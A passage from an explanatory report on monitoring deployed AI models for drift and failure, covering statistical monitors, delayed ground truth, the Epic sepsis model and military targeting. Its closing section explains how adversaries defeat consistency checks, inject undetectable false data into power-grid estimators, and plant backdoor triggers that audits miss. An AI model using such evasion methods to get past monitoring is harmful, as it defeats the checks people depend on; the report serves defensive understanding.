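The chart signals on day 6, although no single day was even two standard deviations above normal.

In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the best setting for k is half the shift the user wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The limit h then determines the average time between false alarms. With k = 0.5, an h of 3.5 gives one false alarm every 200 days on average, and 5.07 gives one every 1,000 days.

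The higher limit slows detection fairly little. By the approximation that Bourazas uses, the chart takes an average of about 10 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, instead of about 7. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. Even at the lower limit, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 56 days. A user who also wants to detect decreases needs a second chart, and together the two give a false alarm every 100 days instead of every 200.

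*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested a CUSUM chart on an AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. The chart tracked the share of scans the system classified as negative, which requires no ground truth. It took an average of 5 days to detect an abrupt shift of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms. *AIM-CU*, a free software tool, calculates the chart's settings from the false alarm rate a user will accept and estimates the resulting detection delay.

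A change in the mix of patients can move such a chart even if the AI is working normally. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a chart that adjusts for this. A statistical model uses details such as age and sex to predict how likely the AI is to report a finding on each scan, and the chart adds up the differences between these predictions and the AI's outputs. Its designers tuned it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI reports a finding. For a finding that the AI normally reports on 10% of scans, doubling the odds means a rise to about 18%.

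CUSUM can also track the result of another test. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applies CUSUM to the MMD between old and new cough recordings.

All these false alarm figures are calculated as if each day's value were independent of the previous day's. Real data often isn't like this. For instance, one busy flu week tends to follow another. Bourazas shows that if the correlation between successive values is 0.5, the average time between false alarms falls from 200 to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors instead.

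### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary p-value is valid only if someone fixes the sample size in advance. A monitor that recalculates it after every record and stops at the first value below 5% will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing ever changes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for continuous monitoring because they don't have this problem.

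An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that multiplies e-values together as records arrive. A larger product is stronger evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). A monitor with an alarm threshold of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often anyone checks it.

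In the missing-field example, the monitor compares the normal rate of 2% with a suspected rate of 3.5%. Each incomplete record multiplies the evidence by 3.5 / 2 = 1.75, and each complete one multiplies it by 96.5 / 98 ≈ 0.985. If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. After 1,000 records with 35 incomplete, the product is about 110, well above the alarm threshold of 20. If the incomplete records arrive at an even pace, the alarm comes after roughly 640 records.

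The calculation depends on the suspected rate. If the true rate rises only to 2.5%, the product tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably never detect the change. Averaging several versions of the calculation, each with a different suspected rate, reduces this problem.

A long run of normal records can also delay detection of a later change. After 1,000 normal records, the product is typically about 0.02, so later evidence has to multiply it a thousandfold to reach 20. Some monitors therefore restart the product regularly, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does for credit-risk models. Restarting can mean replacing the lifetime guarantee with a guaranteed minimum average time between false alarms, as with a CUSUM chart.

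E-values can also be combined by averaging. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if the features are related, so no multiple-testing correction is necessary, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* notes. However, averaging has little advantage over a Bonferroni correction when only one feature changes. If 19 of 20 features have e-values near zero, the last one must reach 400 to bring the average to 20, and 1/400 is the same 0.25% level that Bonferroni requires. Averaging helps more when several features change together.

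*Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting changes in the scores that a language model gives to other models' outputs. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. The e-value monitor raised false alarms on about 3% and detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes. A method related to the CUSUM chart also kept false alarms low, but it missed a subtle change and needed extra data to set its threshold.

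Conformal test martingales apply the same idea without needing a suspected rate. The monitor scores how unusual each new record is and ranks that score among recent ones to get a p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets that small p-values will be more common than an even spread would produce. With one standard bet, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence of change by 5, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by about 0.63.

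The guarantee holds only if the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested this on five real streams, including weather, electricity use and traffic. It used a monitor to decide when to adjust a forecasting system that was correcting itself as it ran. The monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, but in all 135 runs on the real streams, although the guarantee would allow about 7.

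Some of those alarms may have been correct, since Han and Qu don't claim that the real streams were stable. But when they fed the full system artificial data with no drift, the monitor still raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's own corrections apparently broke the assumption. In one weather run, repeated alarms triggered adjustments that made the peak forecasting error about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor.

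Hospital data probably has similar problems. Dolin and colleagues call exchangeability fragile in healthcare, where records are related through time, site and treatment. Han and Qu recommend counting a monitor's alarms on clean data before relying on its guarantee. This check seems sensible for CUSUM charts too.

### Why a shift alarm is not an error alarm

Naveed and colleagues report that teams often use changes in the data as a proxy for falling accuracy when ground truth is unavailable. This proxy can raise false alarms and can also miss real drops in accuracy. A large enough sample makes almost any difference detectable. If the share of incomplete records rises from 2% to 2.1%, a test on 100,000 records gives a z of about 2.3 and raises an alarm at the 5% level, though such a small change is unlikely to matter.

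Even a large change can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their monitor correctly detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had generally treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this didn't hurt accuracy either.

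The cause of an alarm often lies outside the monitored data. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. The drop is harmless if the shop is running a campaign aimed at older customers. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If a software change has corrupted the data, engineers have to repair the pipeline. The alarm looks the same in all three cases, so someone has to check the error logs, the age of the data and the marketing calendar.

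In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that the monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, though the change seemed important. At another hospital, the monitor did detect shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. Both shifts coincided with worse predictions for patients with respiratory disease, for whom the model's AUROC fell by 0.12. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.) One likely reason for the difference is that the monitor compared the model's outputs, so it would not detect a new version of a test that hardly affected the predictions.

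Dolin and colleagues therefore propose two separate tests. The first checks whether the data has changed. The second, which needs ground truth, checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin τ that clinicians choose in advance. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) combine the two kinds of evidence in a study of 1.35 million loans. When measured drift is moderate, their system acts only if the model's calibration has also become poor.

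Concept drift causes the opposite failure, a loss of accuracy with no alarm. In the earlier example of the new blood-pressure guideline, the patients' readings stay the same, so a KS test, an MMD test or a CUSUM chart on the inputs has no change to detect, even with a million records. The drift score of Afdideh and colleagues has the same limit, and they leave detecting concept drift directly to future work.

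## How can accuracy be tracked when correct answers arrive late or never?

Detecting concept drift requires ground truth, which is often late, expensive or missing in both medicine and war. A hospital that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days has to wait 30 days to score each prediction. A biopsy would settle whether a scan shows cancer, but doctors rarely order one when the scan looks clear. An army that flags a truck as a rocket launcher may never learn whether it was right, because the truck drives away or burns in territory the army can't reach.

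Checking predictions against an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests measuring how well a 30-day survival model predicts survival to day 5. A drop in day-5 performance would give a warning up to 25 days sooner, but this check would miss a fault that affects only patients who die in the third week.

Experts can also disagree about what the correct answer is. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have several definitions of when it begins. When University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, they got much worse results than Epic had. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers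 considered imprecise.

### How acting on a prediction changes the answer

People who act on a prediction may prevent the outcome that would have proved it right. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 10 of the 900 the model didn't flag. Doctors treat all 100 flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating.

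| Measure | Without the extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged (sensitivity) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 890 of 900 (99%) | 890 of 900 (99%) |

When treatment prevents the outcome a model predicted, the records make the model look worse even though it is as good as before, and a more effective treatment would make it look worse still. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success and warns that doctors may stop using it. The same thing can happen in war. If a commander sends reinforcements because of a forecast attack and the enemy then calls the attack off, the record shows a false alarm.

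Decisions can also make a bad prediction look right. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, a model retrained on the new records puts the chance at 0%. Nobody learns whether ECMO would have saved these patients, even if the technology has improved.

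Hospitals can try to correct the records for the effect of treatment. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive formulas for this. For the share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without the model, the formula is

true share = recorded share − CE / P(A)

Here P(A) is the share of patients the model flags, and CE is how much the model changes the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, the model prevents 20 cases per 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02. The true share is 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.40, which matches the table.

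Estimating CE is the hard part. Ansari and colleagues multiply the treatment's effect by the share of patients who receive it, before and after the model's introduction, then subtract the earlier product from the later one. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points and the treated share rises from 5% to 15%, CE is (−0.20 × 0.15) − (−0.20 × 0.05) = −0.02.

The simulations used to test the method kept the model's real accuracy constant. When the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded share by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. However, the method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can bias that estimate in ways no one can test for. The method also assumes that the model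 makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influences doctors only through its alerts.

A hospital could avoid the correction by withholding the model's output for a random group of patients and scoring its predictions on them. The output then can't influence the outcomes used to score it, but withholding it becomes hard to defend once the model is part of normal care, because those patients may be worse off. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead, but note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

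### Rejected targets and battle damage assessment

The nearest military equivalent to a patient's outcome is battle damage assessment, in which analysts use imagery and other intelligence to judge whether a weapon hit its aim point, how much damage it caused and whether the target can still function. These assessments can provide ground truth for a targeting system. For example, secondary explosions suggest that a truck really was carrying rockets.

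It is only a partial source, because a strike can go as planned and still be a mistake. At Minab the missile apparently hit the building it was aimed at, so a review limited to physical damage could have counted the strike as a success. The fuller third-stage review, which the Pentagon had not ordered by early July, would have been more likely to reveal that the target was mislabeled.

Damage assessment also covers only the targets that forces strike. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 trucks as launchers and commanders strike 600 of them. Analysts confirm that 540 of the 600, or 90%, were launchers, but nobody inspects the 400 trucks that commanders rejected. The system's accuracy across all 1,000 nominations could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the rejected trucks were launchers, to 94%, if all of them were. The 90% figure reflects both the system's nominations and the commanders' judgment,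 so it could stay the same while the system gets worse and commanders reject more of its nominations.

Checking a random sample of the rejected trucks would narrow the range. If analysts follow up 100 of them and find 30 launchers, about 120 of the 400 were probably launchers, which puts the system's success rate at around 66%. Finding launchers that the system never nominated would take a separate search of areas it had treated as empty.

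### How many cases an audit has to check

An audit takes a random sample of cases, has experts work out the correct answers, and compares them with the system's outputs. The size of the sample depends on how small a drop the audit needs to detect. For a drop in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% detection power, the standard approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

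To detect a drop from 90% to 85%, the audit needs [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 250 cases. It raises an alarm if the system is right on fewer than about 87% of them. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes nearly 1,500 cases. These figures treat the original 90% as exact. If the 90% is estimated from a sample of the same size as the audit, detecting the drop to 85% takes about 540 cases in each sample.

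Sensitivity is much harder to audit, because only patients who have the disease count towards it. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% requires 250 patients with the disease. If 1% of patients have it, experts have to check about 25,000 cases to find that many. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 6,250 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

Checking only the cases the system flagged would never find a missed one, though it would take far less work. A better compromise is to check more of the cases that scored just below the alert threshold and fewer of those with very low scores, then weight the results to match the full population. This saves work if most missed cases scored near the threshold. If they are spread among the very low scores, the estimate depends on a handful of heavily weighted cases.

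Dolin and colleagues point out that an average can hide a decline in accuracy for one group of patients. An audit that tests five groups separately needs about 250 cases from each, or 1,250 in total.

Experts' mistakes can trigger the alarm even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose the system is still right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the experts are wrong in a random 5% of cases. The two then agree in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of cases, which is low enough to trigger the alarm. To avoid this, the baseline and the audit should use the same experts, or at least the same procedure.

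### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. At Michigan, the first warning signs came from nurses, who reported too many alerts. In response, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). Nobody could tell from the number of alerts whether the model had got worse. The new patients were unlike the old ones, but many were also very ill, so some of the extra alerts may well have been correct.

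*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), whose lead author was Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan, checked Epic's model against recorded outcomes from an earlier period. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, only about 12% of which involved sepsis.

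Even that overstates how much the alerts added, because doctors often acted without them. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Of the patients with sepsis it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

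A much smaller audit could have found this sooner. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospitalisations, so about a month of Michigan's admissions would have included 250 cases. But one hospital's audit would not have shown how well the model worked at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

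In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and ran the old version silently alongside it. The study set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure, across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
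|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of all cases.

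The ground truth in this test probably favours version 2. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a lab test for infection. An alert may prompt those orders, so it can help create the label that makes it correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that recorded sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, and that version 1 had already been sending alerts. But only version 2 sent alerts during the test, so only its alerts could influence the orders. Version 2 was also trained on the definition of sepsis used in the test, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Still, the gap between the versions is large, and it remained when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

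By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan results.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence gives an estimate of its accuracy without new labels. The earlier model that finds vehicles in aerial images fell from 92% to 84.5% accuracy in a region where only 30% of the images show towns. If its confidence matches its accuracy on each type of image (95% over towns and 80% over farmland), its average confidence also falls to 84.5%, so a monitor could report the drop before anyone had checked an image.

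The estimate fails if calibration changes. Suppose the farmland in the new region has machinery that the model mistakes for military vehicles, so it is right only 60% of the time there but still reports 80% confidence. Its true overall accuracy is then 70.5%, while the estimate stays at 84.5%. People most need such an estimate when they use a model on unfamiliar data, where its calibration is least certain. The method would have been a poor choice for the first Epic model, since the Michigan study found that the model was poorly calibrated even in ordinary use.

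An audit can test calibration as well as accuracy, for example by checking whether the model is right on about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Both tests require labels, and the calibration test requires enough of them at each level of confidence.

### D3M: watching for disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that compares a model's uncertainty on new data with its uncertainty on familiar data. The idea is that several models can fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar cases. If they disagree more than usual, the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

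The monitor works in three steps:

1. **Train.** Engineers train the model with a final layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each possible answer instead of a single score. The model's official answer comes from averaging over that range.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of familiar records that it didn't train on, say 50 of them. It draws from the ranges 5,000 times, which gives 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set, it calculates the share of the 50 records on which the alternative differs from the official answer, and it keeps the highest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
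3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the same maximum for a batch of 50 new records. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above a chosen quantile of the 1,000 familiar values, for example the 90th percentile.

Suppose 90% of the familiar batches have a maximum disagreement rate below 24%. A new batch with a rate of 30% would then trigger an alarm. By design, about one in ten familiar batches will also trigger one, so a hospital that checks a batch every week should expect about five false alarms a year. None of the steps needs labels for the new data, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data, which may contain private records.

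Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three public datasets where models are known to lose accuracy. For heart disease, they trained the model on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then applied it to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. For CIFAR-10.1, they trained it on a standard collection of small photographs, then applied it to new photographs that other researchers gathered in nearly the same way. For Camelyon17, they trained it to find cancer in tissue slides from three hospitals, then applied it to slides from another hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

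| Dataset | 10 records | 20 records | 50 records | 100 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On 50 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a version of the MMD test raised an alarm 5% of the time, which is no better than chance at a 10% false alarm rate. But on 50 heart patients, a different shift test detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 69% for D3M. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, beat D3M in six of the nine comparisons with batches of 10, 20 or 50, but it needs the original training data and has to train new models during use.

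These rates are probably higher than a hospital would get. For each dataset and batch size, Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that combined few false alarms with the highest detection rate. A hospital can measure false alarms on its own familiar data, but it can't choose settings by how well they detect a change that hasn't happened yet. The averages include only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10%, a filter that a hospital could apply before deployment. Even with this filter, the results varied a lot from run to run. The standard deviation was 33 percentage points on batches of 50 heart patients, so a hospital that trains one monitor could end up with one much worse than average.

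D3M was then tested on the task of predicting death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model trained on older records remained about as accurate on patients from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms, while the rival methods raised more. This result is useful because shift tests raise alarms even when changes are harmless. In a second test, the model learned from patients aged 18 to 52 and then received growing shares of patients over 85. Its performance fell, and D3M detected this, but so did all the other methods, and a simple check of patients' ages would have too.

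### What the guarantee covers

D3M's mathematical guarantee applies only to an idealised version that searches every model in a family that fits the training data. The real monitor approximates this search by drawing random answers from one model. With the settings for heart disease and CIFAR-10.1, the average disagreement rate equals one minus the model's average confidence. That confidence must fall on cases the model can't handle, but it doesn't have to be accurate. If the model made new mistakes and its confidence stayed high, D3M would probably miss them.

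The theory also assumes that there are two possible answers, that the correct answer for any given input hasn't changed, and that the family of models considered includes the true rule. Under those conditions, if the deployed model's error rate rises, at least one model that fits the training data must disagree with it more than before, because the true rule is such a model.

The reverse doesn't follow, since the alternatives may be wrong where the deployed model is right. Nguyen and colleagues try to prove it for cases where disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate and κ is a limit on how much the shift changes the probability of any event. But disagreement between two fixed models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. The protection against false alarms therefore covers shifts that leave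 disagreement unchanged, but not all shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case where the monitor fails no matter how much data it has. If the original model is poor, the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on familiar data that their maximum disagreement can't rise on new data. The monitor then detects a real decline about as often as it raises a false alarm. They recommend training a more accurate model first.

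### Why no label-free method can detect every shift

Suppose two hospitals use the earlier blood-pressure model and have identical patients, but only the second has adopted the new guideline. The model is always right at the first and wrong about 15% of patients at the second. A monitor without labels receives the same readings, outputs and confidence scores from both hospitals, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm at each. If its false alarm rate at the first hospital is 5%, it will detect the problem at the second only 5% of the time.

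Any method that uses only inputs and outputs, however sophisticated, must assume something about how inputs relate to correct answers. Confidence-based estimates assume that calibration still holds, and D3M assumes that the correct answers haven't changed. Checking either assumption requires at least some labels.

A few labels can be enough to detect a large change. At the second hospital, an expert who applies the new guideline to 20 random patients has a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.85²⁰). For a model that used to be always right, one error shows that something has changed.

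## Why is deliberate deception harder to detect than noise?

An adversary can find out what a monitor checks and choose inputs that will pass, whereas noise, such as haze, occurs regardless of what the monitor can detect. Test results therefore predict a monitor's performance less well for deception than for noise. A monitor that detects 90% of loose electrodes in tests will probably detect about 90% of them in use. But if it detects 90% of an enemy's current decoys, the enemy can switch to the kinds it misses.

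### A consistency check with three sensors

Suppose three sensors estimate how far along a road a truck is, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 km. The fusion software averages the readings and computes the squared residual, which is the sum of the squared differences between each reading and the average. Random error alone pushes the squared residual above 6 only 5% of the time, so the software raises an alarm when it exceeds 6.

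In the table, the truck is really at 40 km. To keep the numbers simple, the readings leave out random error.

| Situation | Readings (km) | Estimate (km) | Squared residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings correct | 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 0 | No |
| One reading wrong by 10 | 50, 40, 40 | 43.3 | 67 | Yes |
| Two readings wrong by 10 | 50, 50, 40 | 46.7 | 67 | Yes |
| All three wrong by 10 | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | No |

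Ignoring random error, if one of three sensor readings is off by 10, the squared residual is 6.67² + 3.33² + 3.33² ≈ 67, far above the threshold. If all three are off by the same amount in the same direction, the readings match and the residual is zero. Random error affects these false readings exactly as it would affect true ones, so the monitor detects the deception only 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

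Checking whether three sensors agree works well against noise because independent faults rarely produce the same error. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault on any reading, all three fail together about once in a billion readings, and even then they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. An adversary who controls all three can make them agree on a false value every time.

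If the adversary controls two sensors but can't tamper with the third, the readings might be 50, 50 and 40, and the alarm goes off. One protected sensor is enough to reveal that something is wrong, but the residual doesn't show which readings are false. The truck could be at 40 km with two false readings, or at 50 km with a fault in the third sensor, since protection against tampering doesn't prevent breakdowns. A common rule is to discard the reading that fits worst and repeat the check. In the attack, this would discard the only true reading. The other two agree, so the alarm would stop and the software would report 50 km.

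### False data injection in power grids

The same weakness exists in systems with thousands of sensors. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, demonstrated it for electricity networks, in work they first presented in 2009. A control centre can't directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so its software works out the unknown quantities from meter readings:

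z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities, and e is random error. The matrix H gives the effect of each unknown on each reading, and is worked out from the layout of the grid and its lines. In the truck example, x is the truck's position and H is a column of three ones.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and it raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. Suppose an adversary adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, so the residual is

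(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before, so the check can't detect the change, even though the estimate is now wrong by c. In the truck example, c is 10.

The adversary also needs to control enough meters. Liu and colleagues prove that in a system with m meters and n unknowns, any set of more than m − n meters is enough to cause some undetectable error. With three meters and one unknown, m − n is 2, so the adversary needs all three. One of their simulated grids has 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, so the guarantee requires roughly 820 meters. But an adversary who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. In most cases, 10 were enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount, because each quantity affects only a few meters near it.

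Protecting some of the meters can prevent this. No hidden error is possible if the protected meters alone are enough to work out x. That takes at least n meters, or about 300 in this grid. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) is about how to choose meters that protect only certain quantities, which can take fewer meters.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge practical limits to the attack. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded places, and experienced operators may notice something odd. Their analysis also uses a simplified, linear model of the grid.

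Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the result to the full nonlinear model and remove one of these obstacles. The physically possible readings form a curved surface within the space of all imaginable readings, and the residual measures how far the actual readings are from that surface. False readings on this surface pass the check, however the adversary arrived at them. In simulations of grids with 14 to 200 nodes, Xiao and Weng approximated the surface from past readings and general physics, without the grid's detailed layout. An adversary would still need past readings and control of the meters. Xiao and Weng conclude that grids need defences besides consistency checks.

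### Decoys, camouflage and false signals

An adversary can give a system false information without breaking into any computer. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A drone that films such a decoy is working correctly, so a check for sensor faults would find none.

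The decoys apparently distorted Russia's damage assessments too. A US diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more of the launchers than the US had sent. An accuracy audit that used such claims as ground truth would count an AI system's mistakes as successes.

Camouflage causes the opposite error to a decoy by making a real target look like something else. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the image would probably still see a plane, so this kind of camouflage is easier to expose than a good decoy.

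Jamming drowns out a satellite navigation signal, so the receiver loses its position and the user usually knows that data is missing. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver shows a plausible but wrong position. During the war that began in October 2023, spoofing in Israel and Lebanon made phones and aircraft show their position as Beirut's airport. Comparing several receivers would not have revealed the error, because they would all have picked up the same false signal and agreed on the wrong position.

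Adversaries can also falsify the data that sensors share. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed two NATO warships sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported that live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. The webcams exposed the false tracks because their footage didn't depend on the tracking data.

### Data corruption as a military strategy

An enemy who could edit a target database could deliberately cause an error like the one at Minab. An age limit on entries would not catch it, because whoever changes an entry's label can also give it a recent date. Public evidence that anyone has done this to a military target database is hard to find. Such attacks may be rare, or the victims may have missed them or kept quiet.

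Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They list the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI decision support. One form of corruption is data poisoning, which means planting data that a system will later learn from or retrieve. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, explains that propaganda works only if people read or watch it, whereas data poisoning can affect users who never see the planted material, by changing the search results or recommendations they receive.

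*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, treats data poisoning as a method the US might use as well as a threat it might face. In one of its examples, software trained on contaminated terrain data misreads the tactical features of a battlefield. Attackers can also poison the data developers use to retrain a model, or plant text for a language model to read.

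Backdoors are a form of poisoning that monitors are especially likely to miss. The planted data trains the model to behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, such as a marking painted on a vehicle. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls it intractable to test for every possible trigger. An audit could find that the model is right 95% of the time, and that figure would hold except when an enemy used the trigger.

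Generative AI may also make false material easier to produce. In August 2026, a US Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

### Detecting adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Building models that classify such inputs correctly has proved difficult, so many researchers have tried the seemingly easier task of detecting and rejecting them.

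In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten early detection methods against attacks designed for each one. Five gave no extra protection, three gave only a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is much easier than classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector that labels an original image correctly, and that either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε of it. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2:

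1. Run the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct.

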